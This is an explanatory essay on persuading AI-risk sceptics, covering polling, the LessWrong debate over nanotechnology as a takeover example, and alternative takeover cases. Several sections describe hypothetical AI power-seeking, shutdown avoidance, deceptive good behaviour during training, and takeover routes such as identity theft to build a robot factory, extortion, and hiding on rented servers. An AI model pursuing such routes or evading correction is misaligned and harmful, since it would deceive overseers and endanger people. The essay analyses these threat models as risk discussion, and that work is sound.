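# Choosing and ordering arguments about AI risk for audiences that doubt it

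## What does an advocate have to decide when listeners doubt AI risk?

Arguments about AI risk are reasons to think that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. AI researchers, philosophers, campaigners and some employees of AI companies present these arguments to officials, journalists, colleagues and voters, many of whom remain unconvinced. The worst risks are called existential, meaning that they threaten human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future, though pollsters usually ask only about extinction. A doubting audience is a group of listeners who think an AI catastrophe is impossible, very unlikely or not worth attention now.

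Advocates have long disagreed about what to tell listeners who doubt AI risk. In 2013 a reader of LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion, accepted the danger but asked whether scenarios involving nanotechnology made the whole case less credible. The answer depends partly on how much of the case rests on those scenarios, and most of it does not.

### The standard case

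The case for AI risk usually has three steps: people will build very capable AI, that AI may be misaligned, and misaligned AI would win a conflict with people.

The argument for AI risk can assume AI less capable than the superintelligence advocates often describe, which would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote one of the most careful versions of the argument, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). According to the summary of his premises in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), the systems need only beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy and persuasion. They must also make plans based on a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining and keeping power over people would achieve.

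A misaligned AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, though those goals need not be hostile. Power helps with almost any goal, and a system can't achieve its goals once someone switches it off, so the worry is that a capable misaligned system would try to gain power and avoid correction whatever its goals were.

The last step is loss of control, which is what advocates call it when people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. In Carlsmith's version, the catastrophe is that this loss becomes permanent and covers all of humanity. The 2023 review adds that the power-seeking has to reach that scale "in aggregate", so it could happen through many systems gaining power over time or through one system winning a single conflict.

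An advocate may mention molecular nanotechnology when a listener asks how software could defeat humanity. The term refers to hypothetical machines that build objects, including copies of themselves, by placing molecules precisely. The advocate usually means it as an example of the least a superintelligence could do, not as a forecast of what it would do. The example bears only on the claim that AI would win, so a listener who thinks such machines are impossible has not shown a fault in the claims about capability or misalignment. The claim that AI would win also still holds if there is some other way to win.

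In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) reduce the case to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They sort the ways humanity might survive by which premise fails. The three-step version is more useful for talking to doubters, because someone who expects AI to be obedient and someone who expects to be able to unplug it both reject the second premise but need different answers.

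### Four kinds of doubt

A listener may doubt that AI will become so capable. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, and one replied, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!"

A listener may instead accept that AI could become highly capable but doubt that it would turn harmful, typically because they think a program does what its programmers tell it to do.

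A listener can also doubt that hostile AI could win, expecting that someone would switch it off. Advocates tend to treat this objection as a beginner's mistake, which it sometimes is, but some people who raise it have read the literature. The philosophy paper *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines whether the leading informal and formal accounts of why advanced AI might resist shutdown strengthen the case for existential risk, and concludes that a clearer view of the problem may raise problems for the traditional arguments.

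The last kind of doubt is about priority. A listener may accept every step of the argument, or have no view on the steps, and still think that other problems deserve attention first. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie make an expert version of this complaint in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argue that a focus on extinction in the distant future may keep society from dealing with the damage AI does today. Harms that people see now or expect soon, such as lost jobs or harm to children, are called proximate harms, and they compete with extinction for attention.

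Among the general public, the most common sort of objection comes from people who accept the risk but rank it below climate change. The standard case for AI risk contains no reply to them. Carlsmith explicitly sets aside how work on the risk compares with work on other issues. The forum post *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* sorts doubters under five invented headings ("Fizzlers", "How-skeptics", "Why-skeptics", "Solvabilists" and "Anthropociders"), none of which is for people who hold this view.

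### What doubters say when someone asks them

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That June, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults whether they agreed. Jamie Elsey and David Moss estimated from the answers that 59% of American adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed (*US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, 2023).

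Rethink Priorities then asked people for their reasons. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, it recruited 1,101 new respondents from an online panel, asked whether they agreed with the statement, and had them explain their answer in their own words. Two coders sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and one comment could count under several. Most of the themes fit one kind of doubt or another, though the coders did not sort by the steps of the argument.

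| Theme in the comment | Share of the 342 | Kind of doubt it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | Priority |
| AI would not cause extinction | 23.4% | Often unstated |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Capability, often with priority |
| People will control AI | 8.8% | That it would turn harmful, sometimes that it could win |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | Mixed |
| AI is not capable of harm | 5.0% | Capability, or that it would turn harmful |
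| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | None in particular |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% | That it could win |

The wording probably explains part of the figure for priorities. The sentence respondents read placed AI beside nuclear war, and many objected to the comparison ("It's not nuclear war bad"). Rethink Priorities noted that people who object to it might still support action on AI. But many respondents raised problems that the sentence did not mention, especially climate change. Respondents younger than the median age raised other priorities more often than older respondents did (43.3% versus 27.8%).

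Those who said "not yet" mostly treated AI's present limits as decisive. "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages", one wrote, "so it feels like we're not close to this". That conclusion also depends on two unstated assumptions, that AI will not improve soon and that people could prepare in time if it did. The first has become harder to defend. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) cited measurements in which the length of tasks that AI completes on its own had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024. An advocate can dispute the second assumption separately, without predicting any date.

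The bottom of the table is the part relevant to nanotechnology. About ten people mentioned science fiction, and two mentioned AI's lack of a body, which is the objection a nanotechnology story is best suited to answer. In *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*, 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on such risks, says it had worried for ten years about sounding like "sci fi". Given these numbers, that worry seems overdone.

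This is decent evidence about which objections come to mind first, but weak evidence about which ones sustain people's doubt. The sentence described no mechanism, so respondents had no strange story to reject. People also seldom report using the absurdity heuristic, the habit of rejecting a claim without examining it because it sounds strange. They are more likely to give a respectable reason afterward, and Rethink Priorities warned that its respondents may have done so. The sample was also small and not weighted to match the population.

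There is independent evidence of priority doubt. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies that asked 2,147 people in the United States and China about human extinction from any cause. Participants thought preventing it was important and wanted society to spend far more on it. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but people said the chance would have to be around 30% before prevention became the highest priority. Giving them reasons did little to change how they ranked it against other issues. An advocate may therefore convince a listener that AI risk is real, and the listener may still rank it well below other issues.

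### How large the doubting audience is now

American opinion has moved considerably towards the advocates' view since 2023. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released on 30 September, found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A quarter were not so concerned or not concerned at all. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported on a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's polling organisation. In that poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8% wanted it faster.

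A single poll's results depend on its wording, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five polls that used random samples. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, 37% chose it. But negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five polls, including Pew's, where the split was 52% to 9%.

By the narrowest count, about a quarter of American adults doubt the risk. For an advocate's purposes the figure is larger, because it is easy to say you are concerned. Roser reads the Quinnipiac result as showing that 73% believe there is a risk to humanity's survival, but a respondent could be "somewhat concerned" and still think the risk tiny, or never think about it again. In the June 2023 survey, 59% agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority, but 68% said that in daily life they worried only a little or not at all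 about AI's negative effects.

People who are concerned about AI may also have a different danger in mind. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% said they worried more about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% said they worried more about autonomous AI. Someone in the larger group can be alarmed about AI and still doubt that it would act against people on its own.

Doubt also varies between groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives had this worry in 2023. The share has since risen to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, at 44%. These figures don't apply to other countries. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reported that more adults felt positive about AI than negative in 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup asked.

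### Three decisions, and three ways to judge them

An advocate facing any of these audiences has to decide what to include. Adding a named weapon or a dated sequence of events can make a story more vivid but less probable, because more has to be true for the story to hold. Such an addition is called a burdensome detail. The advocate also has to decide whether to present only the case or to raise objections to it as well, which makes the message two-sided.

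The advocate then has to decide what to put first. This choice matters because a listener who stops paying attention after two minutes hears only the opening. The difficulty is inferential distance, the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already accepts and the conclusion. Fake videos and lost jobs are much closer to what most people already accept than self-copying molecular machines are.

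An advocate has to decide what to leave out as well as how to order the arguments, because the omitted argument may be the one the advocate believes most strongly. A speaker who privately expects AI to cause human extinction but talks for an hour only about jobs is not being candid, and changing the order of the arguments would not fix that.

Whether any of these choices succeeds depends on what the advocate wants from the listener. Researchers have measured how likely people say a catastrophe is, whether they support a policy, and what they do. Getting people to act, for example by signing a petition, is called mobilisation, and it is distinct from changing what they believe.

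Stated probability is a shaky measure of belief in AI risk, though it looks like the most direct one. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities gave people a verbal scale and estimated that 66% of Americans thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". Two months later it asked for a percentage, and the median answer was 15%. That was three times the median that Coleman and colleagues found for extinction from all causes together, which cannot be less likely than extinction from AI alone. The samples differed, but a gap of that size suggests that many people make up a number on the spot. The level of the answers therefore means little, but experiments can still detect a change by comparing groups that answer the same question.

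The three measures can also rank the same arguments differently. An argument that moves a listener from 5% to 15% triples the stated probability, but in *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, 15% is only half of what people say they would need before they put preventing extinction first. Support for a policy can also exceed belief in the risk. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, 41% of those aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, but 77% of that age group wanted Congress to address the risk of losing control of it. (The institute used an opt-in panel and agree-or-disagree questions, which tend to inflate support for whatever is proposed.) Elsey and Moss warned in 2023 that people might back specific measures without accepting that AI is comparable to nuclear war, or accept the comparison and oppose the measures.

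What listeners do may not match what they believe about AI risk. A parent who hears about chatbots and children may sign a petition that evening and still think extinction is absurd, while a colleague who follows the whole argument about misalignment may raise their estimate of the risk to 20% and do nothing about it.

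## Why did nanotechnology become the standard example, and why did some supporters want it dropped?

Molecular nanotechnology was the American engineer Eric Drexler's idea. He described it for general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and made the technical case in an MIT thesis and the textbook *Nanosystems* (1992). Chemists normally mix ingredients and let the molecules collide at random. Drexler proposed machines far smaller than a cell, with gears, belts and arms, that would put each molecule where the designer wanted it. *What is a Nanofactory?*, a web page by the Nanofactory Collaboration, a group of researchers who later tried to build such a factory, describes a device perhaps small enough for a desktop that would turn simple fuels such as natural gas into large objects exact to the atom.

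### How a separate danger became AI's weapon

Around 2000, a small circle of futurists worried about both AI and nanotechnology, and some of them saw AI as a defense against the dangers of nanotechnology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described both as transforming technologies with unprecedented risks (Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*). He wanted superintelligence to come first because it could help people survive the arrival of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on AI at the Singularity Institute and later founded LessWrong, saw more urgency. In a 1999 message reprinted in a satirical forum post, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?*, he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival, expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, and wanted AI built quickly to prevent it.

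A few years later, in a book chapter he drafted in 2006, Yudkowsky reversed the roles, making AI the danger and nanotechnology the tool it uses (Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*). In this scenario, an AI that thinks much faster than people gets outsiders to make a first, crude generation of molecular machines, then uses those to make better ones. Within about a week it can act on the physical world at its own speed, without human labour or factories. Yudkowsky stressed that this was only the route he could think of, and that an AI would choose another if something blocked it. *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, includes a harsher version in which the machines copy themselves, spread around the world and kill the whole population at the same moment.

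Nanotechnology appealed to advocates partly because it connects intelligence to physical power in a single step. A LessWrong commenter quoted the physicist John Cramer's remark that nanotechnology would reduce any manufacturing problem to "essentially a software problem", and software is where people most expect AI to excel. The example also undercuts the reassuring idea that an AI would have to keep people alive to run the power stations. Drexler had already published the calculations in a textbook that advocates could cite. Another commenter's explanation, which is probably also true, is that people on LessWrong used nanotechnology in their examples because they took it for granted, along with cryonics and other futurist ideas.

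Yudkowsky offers the nanotechnology scenario as a lower bound because he can't predict what methods would be found by something much better than he is at finding them. In a draft discussing how to predict the behavior of AI designs, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that an engineer can say a bridge will hold at least 30 tons without knowing the exact weight it will support. An advocate could use the same reasoning to say that a superintelligence would be at least this dangerous without knowing what it would actually do.

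Yudkowsky also had his listeners in mind. He complained in *AGI Ruin* that "superintelligence" makes most people think of someone of very high status who "went to double college", and that they don't see why that would be dangerous. The example of a weapon that kills everyone at once makes the danger clear and shows that he means something far more capable than a clever person.

### What leplen objected to

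The 2013 complaint came from leplen, a LessWrong user who was finishing a doctorate in computational materials science. In the full title of *For FAI* (2013), leplen asked whether molecular nanotechnology was "putting our best foot forward". "FAI" stood for friendly AI, an older name for AI that is safe for people. But leplen was "fully convinced" that an AI smarter than people could take control of the Earth.

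leplen's first objection in the post was about physics. To move single atoms, a machine has to overcome the strong bonds that hold them, and the equations that describe atoms get much harder to solve with every particle added. leplen compared the task to building a chosen Lego structure by shaking a large bin of bricks while blindfolded. The bin's walls stand for chemists' clumsy tools, and the blindfold stands for the way measuring atoms disturbs them. leplen did not claim to have shown that nanotechnology was impossible, and later said they had no strong opinion on whether it was.

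The second complaint is that the nanotechnology example looks bad to readers who know the field. Seeing writers pass over those difficulties, leplen wrote, "sets off every crackpot alarm I have". A technical reader would see the whole movement as "people on the internet who have their own ideas about physics". leplen had read a good deal of LessWrong before meeting the nanobots, and thought that if the nanobots had come first, the movement would have looked like soft science fiction, not worth a second look. leplen was nervous about showing the material to colleagues, and thought the people most likely to react this way were physicists and others who notice when an explanation skips a step, whom the movement should want.

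leplen also thought the example unnecessary, since an AI could take power by ordinary political means such as manipulating people and rigging elections. That made it a burdensome detail. leplen could think of "all sorts" of objections to nanotechnology and very few to superhuman AI, so an advocate who joined the two was tying a strong claim to a weaker one.

leplen was describing a personal reaction and allowed that "maybe it's just me". Another commenter wrote that experts in chemistry commonly find molecular nanotechnology preposterous, because ordinary synthesis resembles shaking a bin of Lego. So chemists and materials scientists probably did react this way in 2013, but this is much weaker evidence of how voters would react.

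### What the defenders said

Yudkowsky answered by citing *Nanosystems*. "There's lots and lots of physics", he wrote, and people had already had this discussion. leplen replied that a point could be settled for Yudkowsky without being settled for his audience. Other commenters took Yudkowsky's side and said that anyone who thought the physics was harder than Drexler claimed should go through the book and show where it failed. leplen had not managed to get and read the book in the three days since posting, but offered to do so.

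Yudkowsky then objected to a pattern in which a critic says a claim has no support, somebody provides it, and the critic replies that talking about the claim is bad publicity anyway. He was willing to consider the point about publicity, but he wanted leplen to withdraw the point about physics first.

Readers were entitled to answer leplen's physics, since the post spends a long paragraph on binding energies. But leplen's complaint was about presentation, which a textbook does not answer. The post raised that question in its title and protested, "I don't care about MNT. I do care about FAI." (MNT is molecular nanotechnology.) leplen's best illustration was a pair of theorems, about fifty years old, which imply that one can determine the lowest energy of a system of atoms without knowing its wave function, the usual full description of its state. The result is true but looks false, and a writer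 who states it without a citation will lose readers who can't check it. The same would apply to nanotechnology even if Drexler were right about everything. The commenters who replied mostly ignored this point and took up the offer to review Drexler's physics.

Much of the thread went the same way, with commenters arguing about bacteria, vacuum chambers and the department that gave Drexler his doctorate. One calculated that bus-sized mining robots, doubling in number every week, would cover the planet in 44 weeks. leplen expressed deep regret that the discussion had gone this way. The thread isn't a clean test of whether nanotechnology distracts readers, because leplen's post had invited an argument about physics. But most of these readers already accepted AI risk, and they still had trouble discussing anything else once nanotechnology came up.

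The best defence of the example also concerned audiences. One commenter wrote that many people say an AI is "just a computer", will need humanity to do things for it, and so will never kill everyone. Nanotechnology gives them an obvious way that could be wrong. A critic answered that God or the Devil would work equally well as an example, and that speakers lose credibility when someone refutes a bad argument they have made. The commenter didn't expect a refutation, because a listener could say at most that nanotechnology might be impossible. The speaker could then ask whether the listener would bet the human species on that.

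That answer might persuade a listener with no opinion about the physics, but leplen's colleagues would think it evaded the question. The defence also gives advocates a reason to mention nanotechnology only when they meet one particular objection, which hardly any of the doubters in the Rethink Priorities survey raised.

Another commenter objected to leplen's alternative, arguing that people see politics as the easy route to power because they specialize in manipulating each other, and that an AI might find chemistry easier. leplen replied that people are the natural place for a new AI to start because they control most of the resources it would need.

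### Does the detail make the case weaker?

Nanotechnology is a burdensome detail only if the advocate's claim depends on it. "AI will kill everyone with nanotechnology" must be less probable than "AI will kill everyone". But as one of leplen's critics pointed out, "AI could, for example, use nanotechnology" requires only that nanotechnology or something equally powerful is possible. Another commenter said there were a dozen such technologies, so at least one was likely to work.

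To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a hostile superintelligence has four possible routes to victory, one of them nanotechnology, and each independently has a 20% chance of working. The chance that all four fail is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the AI has a 59% chance of winning. If the advocate drops nanotechnology from the argument, the other three routes still give the AI a 49% chance. But a listener who thinks the argument depends on nanotechnology would give it only a 20% chance of being right.

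| Invented assumption | Chance that AI wins, counting nanotechnology | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent routes at 20% each | 59% | 49% |
| The same, but the listener gives nanotechnology only 2% | 50% | 49% |
| A 50% chance that every route fails together; otherwise each works 40% of the time | 44% | 39% |
| The listener thinks AI needs nanotechnology to win, and gives it 20% | 20% | None |
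| The listener thinks AI needs nanotechnology to win, and gives it 2% | 2% | None |

The rows with 2% describe someone like leplen's colleagues. The example adds about one percentage point to the case if they understand it correctly, but if they misunderstand it, they come away with 2% instead of 49%. On these numbers, leading with nanotechnology is a bad bet with a materials scientist, even for an advocate who thinks nanotechnology is likely to work. The arithmetic leaves out the possibility that a vivid example would make a listener take the other routes more seriously, which would raise every number in the table.

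The routes are not independent, because they share causes of failure. The AI may be less capable than advocates expect, or people may notice what it is doing and stop it before any route succeeds. The third row keeps each route's overall chance at 20% but assumes that a shared cause makes all of them fail half the time, which lowers the chance that at least one succeeds from 59% to 44%. If the routes always succeeded or failed together, that chance would be 20%, the same as for a single route. An advocate who says there are a dozen ways for AI to win therefore has to explain why one good defence would not block most of them.

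Listing many far-fetched routes doesn't help much either. One commenter suggested that an AI might use a computer's hard drive to build machines out of subatomic particles. The commenter put the chance of this at almost zero, but thought that such ideas, taken together, had a decent chance of including one that worked. leplen compared this to a financial adviser who mentions at every meeting that you might win the lottery. Arithmetic supports leplen's objection. A thousand independent routes with a one-in-a-million chance each give a total of about 0.1%, so the argument from many routes needs a few that the listener already finds believable.

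An advocate who calls nanotechnology a lower bound, rather than one route among several, has to defend the physics. A bridge said to hold "at least 30 tons" must hold 30 tons, and Yudkowsky wrote in the 2006 draft that making such a vague statement rigorously may take much the same theory as calculating the exact figure. If nanotechnology might not work, or might take decades, then it is only a candidate, and calling it the minimum claims too much. Yudkowsky thinks the minimum is sound because he thinks detailed analysis has shown what nanotechnology could do.

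### Would the machines work?

The most famous critic was Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry. Between 2001 and 2003 he argued that a machine would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, that the fingers would be too fat to fit in the space, and that atoms would stick to them. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes bring reacting molecules together without any. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water and can make only a limited range of things. One commenter in leplen's thread thought Smalley had invented the design he attacked, and *Grey goo is unlikely*, a forum post sceptical of nanobots, mentions the same charge. But Smalley's point about water doesn't depend on fingers. A biologist in the thread extended it, arguing that living things build from a few dozen standard parts, make errors at every step,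 and use a lot of energy repairing themselves.

A 2006 report by the US National Academies concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what speeds, error rates or range of reactions systems for manufacturing with atomic precision would achieve, and it favoured funding experiments. Umbrello and Baum (2018) gave a similar assessment in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, writing that the technology did not exist and might not be feasible, but could have dramatic effects if it was.

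A computational physicist who writes as titotal looked into what had happened when people tried to build it. titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, took the title from *AGI Ruin*, where the killing machines are "diamondoid", meaning made of something stiff and diamond-like. The main attempt was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which began in the early 2000s and hoped to have commercial factories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, every paper on its publication list was theoretical or computational. One paper simulated a tool that carries a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface and leaves them there. The better of two versions failed in four runs out of five. (A later paper reported that a more advanced simulation succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe.)

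Only one experimental team joined, led by Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, who had begun as a critic of the idea. He told titotal that ten months of work on diamond had produced only a few poor images of the surface, and that his team did much better after switching to silicon. Without a clear image, nobody can tell whether an atom has landed in the right place. titotal found almost no mention of the approach after 2013, and guessed that at the current rate of research it would take at least 60 years, if it happened at all.

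Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied that human progress was the wrong measure, and asked instead whether a million superintelligences could build a nanofactory in a few years. He guessed 50% for some very powerful kind and 5% for one made of diamond-like material. titotal put the diamond-like version at 10% or less, but was more than 95% confident that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria was possible in principle. titotal saw laboratory work as the obstacle, because an AI working in secret would have to either employ people, who work at human speed, or have an automated laboratory built, which would also take people and probably years. Kokotajlo thought such a laboratory might take less than a year if a whole country helped. He admitted that he had made up his 50% figure, and suspected that titotal's figures were also made up.

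titotal based part of this on what AI could do for a physicist in 2023, which was mostly to help with code and paperwork, and that part is now out of date. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in *AGI Ruin*. Critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict the shapes that proteins fold into, he wrote, and one heard less of this after AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts them. It's a fair warning to anyone whose doubts rest on what computers can't yet calculate. But AlphaFold 2 learned from decades of laboratory measurements of proteins, and nobody has a comparable stock of measurements for Drexler's machines.

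The two sides disagree less about what physics allows than about how fast anyone could build the machines. A commenter in leplen's thread who had tried to make a career in nanotechnology made a similar point in 2013, saying that Drexler had the physics right but that Yudkowsky's claims about how easily an AI could build the machines went well beyond Drexler's own. Nobody has shown whether a superintelligence could do it in a week. It is therefore reasonable to list nanotechnology as a possible route, but not to call the week-long version a lower bound.

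None of this bears on whether AI would be misaligned. In the LessWrong discussion of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a commenter called the investigation broadly a non sequitur, and titotal replied that it examined one proposed method of killing people and was never presented as debunking AI risk as a whole.

### "Diamondoid bacteria" and "grey goo"

titotal also checked the phrase itself. "Diamondoid bacteria" had no matches in Google Scholar, and its first appearance online seemed to be a post by Yudkowsky in 2021. It sounds like an established scientific term, so a reader who looks it up and finds nothing will assume that the writer is making things up. Émile Torres, a critic of the movement, had already cited it as a reason to dismiss AI risk, calling it "patently ridiculous". Joseph Carlsmith, who takes the risk very seriously, listed it among the things that had made the subject feel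 unreal to him. Two readers prove little, but leplen had predicted this reaction ten years earlier, and one of the two was on Yudkowsky's side. In November 2023 Yudkowsky commented that he had mostly switched to "covalently bonded", because "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of any known way to assemble diamond. He had changed the word and kept the example.

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that self-copying nanomachines might escape control and consume the living world, a danger that became known as "grey goo". The technical case against it is fairly strong. One of leplen's commenters quoted a physics professor as saying, "we already have grey goo. It's called bacteria." Bacteria have not consumed the planet in billions of years, partly because they run short of materials. *Grey goo is unlikely* gives the example of iron, whose scarcity often limits the growth of algae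 and bacteria, and argues that nanobots built from rare materials would face the same limit. Defenders of the grey goo scenario reply that evolution never produced a jet aircraft either, so the limits of bacteria are a poor guide to what engineers could design.

The story spread anyway, helped by Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), and by 2003 Smalley was accusing Drexler and his circle of frightening children. In 2004 Drexler backed away from it, arguing in a paper with Chris Phoenix that molecular manufacturing did not need free-roaming machines that copied themselves, because a factory fixed in one place could do the work. They thought someone could still build the dangerous kind, but that it would be very difficult and there would be little reason to do it. They worried more about ordinary weapons made with the new methods. Two years later Yudkowsky drafted his chapter, and self-copying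 machines returned to the discussion as something an AI would use.

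## Can the case be made without unfamiliar technology, and what is lost?

leplen suggested replacing nanotechnology with ordinary politics but never worked the replacement out. Nine years later José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, tried something close to it in *Set Sail For Fail?* (2022). He quoted leplen's complaint as what "I and many others think" on reading about nanobots, and set out to learn how much danger would remain if he took the science fiction away.

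### What Ricón removed and what he kept

Ricón noticed that writers on AI risk said a lot about whether advanced AI would arrive and whether it would be misaligned, but little about how it would win. When they did discuss this, they usually relied on advanced nanotechnology, recursive self-improvement (an AI making itself smarter, then using the gain to make itself smarter still), or manipulation so skilled that it could talk anyone into anything. He found these scenarios hard to reason about because any of the three might run into physical limits.

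So he assumed all three were impossible. His AI can build robots and ordinary weapons but no molecular machines beyond what biology can already do, it stays roughly as clever as it was at the start, and it persuades people no better than the best human con artist. He also assumed that no further scientific discovery would give the AI radically new weapons.

That leaves speed, memory and planning. To illustrate their combined effect, Ricón imagines the whole staff of Google linked by telepathy, able to remember whatever they like, and thinking 100 times faster than ordinary people. This company would lose almost none of the effort that real companies lose to meetings, staff turnover and office politics. He thinks it could threaten humanity's existence if it had enough time.

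Most of the essay is about what such a system could do with ordinary tools. It could extort money online, as criminals already do. In 2021 a meat company paid hackers $11 million to get its American operations back. In Ricón's most developed story, the AI steals somebody's identity, registers a company through online services that never ask to meet the founder, and hires an assistant to appear in person. It poses as a reclusive engineer who is spending an inheritance on robots. The company's factory builds robots until they can run it themselves. Ricón points out weaknesses in the plan. Employees would talk about how fast the work was going, and somebody would eventually notice a fully automated factory, which the AI would then have to defend.

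His one very large assumption is that somebody has given the AI the goal of making the Earth uninhabitable. He is open about this assumption, which lets him study the fight without asking why there would be one. But it leaves him with little to offer a listener who doubts that AI would turn harmful, and he partly shares that doubt. In an appendix he argues that the training methods of 2022 would probably not produce a system that schemes against its makers, and he calls those methods "most likely safe to scale". He answers such a listener by saying that somebody, somewhere, could deliberately give an AI a murderous goal, which is a fair worry but concerns what people might do rather than misalignment.

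Ricón also concedes that the risk he has left is "strictly smaller" than the risk with self-improvement included. It has to be, since a more capable AI could do everything the limited one can. The biggest practical loss is that an AI without nanotechnology needs either human cooperation or many general-purpose robots, and he isn't sure that anyone can engineer good robots without trial and error and experts on site. His AI is also easier to fight, because it is too big for home computers and would have to run in large data centres, which their owners could secure. (Several reviewers of the essay thought he underestimated how far a model could be shrunk or spread across many machines.) These limits lead him to the hopeful conclusion that society can improve its odds by making itself harder to defeat.

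The essay reached at least one of its intended readers. A newcomer to the effective altruism movement wrote that the usual introductions, about runaway intelligence and an AI that turns the world into paperclips, had seemed too stupid to think about, and that Ricón's version made them reconsider. This is only one person, who was already interested enough to go looking.

### Other premises an advocate can drop

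Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) makes the case without superintelligence. Karnofsky assumes AI about as capable as a person working remotely, and argues that the danger comes from the number of copies. He uses an estimate that training the first such system would take about 10³⁰ calculations, and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. The company that trained the system could instead use it to run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal in number to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

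Ricón objected that this estimate accounts for calculations but not memory. By his figures, the chips that trained GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, could hold only about 90 copies of it. He raised that a hundredfold to allow for future savings, which still leaves it far short of hundreds of millions. His count is probably too low, because one loaded copy can work on many tasks at once. He also thought the number hardly mattered, since a single fast system would be dangerous enough. Karnofsky avoided exotic technology but ended up depending on an engineering estimate, the kind of claim a technical listener will attack.

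Karnofsky's argument is most useful with people who say that AI has no body or that someone would unplug it. He asks readers to picture a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. To find somewhere safe from shutdown, the AIs might recruit human allies to rent servers for them, or use a company's own servers while pretending to do its work. Like Ricón, he sets motive aside, supposing that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that want to overthrow humanity. He thinks that anyone who accepts that AI could win should already be worried, and should ask why it wouldn't be dangerous. But someone who believes that programs do what programmers tell them will think this is why AI wouldn't be dangerous.

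In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of methods for training AI on human feedback, makes the case without a sudden takeover by a single system. He starts from the fact that machine learning is best at goals people can measure. In his scenario, police forces use it to reduce complaints, which is easier than reducing crime. Companies use it to raise profits and find that manipulating customers works. Each institution gets better at producing good numbers while people slowly lose the ability to steer society, and everyone never agrees at any one point that something has gone wrong.

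The second half explains why an AI system might seek influence, a motive the other two writers assume. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that wanted influence for its own purposes would also score well, because doing well in training is a good way to get influence. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. Any that it did produce would behave well until a war or a serious cyberattack, when so many automated systems could fail together that people couldn't recover. In a less dramatic version, military leaders issue an order and find that it has no effect.

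This is the best of the three for a listener who can't see why AI would turn on anyone, but it has two drawbacks. The first half of the story leaves people without influence but possibly quite rich, and Christiano admits the process would look a lot like corporate lobbying for a while. Some listeners won't call that a catastrophe. The story also assumes AI spreads through the economy before the crisis. Christiano writes that if progress were fast enough, his expectations would look more like the usual image of a sudden takeover. The speed affects what a listener will support, because someone who expects a slow decline can reasonably think governments will adjust the rules as they go. An advocate who expects a fast takeover can't substitute the slow story just because it sounds better.

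Michael Nielsen, a scientist who wrote a book on neural networks, goes furthest, making a case that doesn't depend on misalignment. In *ASI existential risk* (2025) he argues that talk of AI "going rogue" has led many people to dismiss the whole danger, because they are used to technology that people control. He thinks the basic problem is how much power superintelligence would give to anyone who has it, including a doomsday cult with a perfectly obedient system. This should appeal to the half of Americans who told Quinnipiac that they worried more about people misusing AI. But Nielsen also believes that work on aligning AI speeds up the danger by making AI easier to sell, a conclusion that many advocates don't want to reach and that is awkward for anyone raising money for alignment research.

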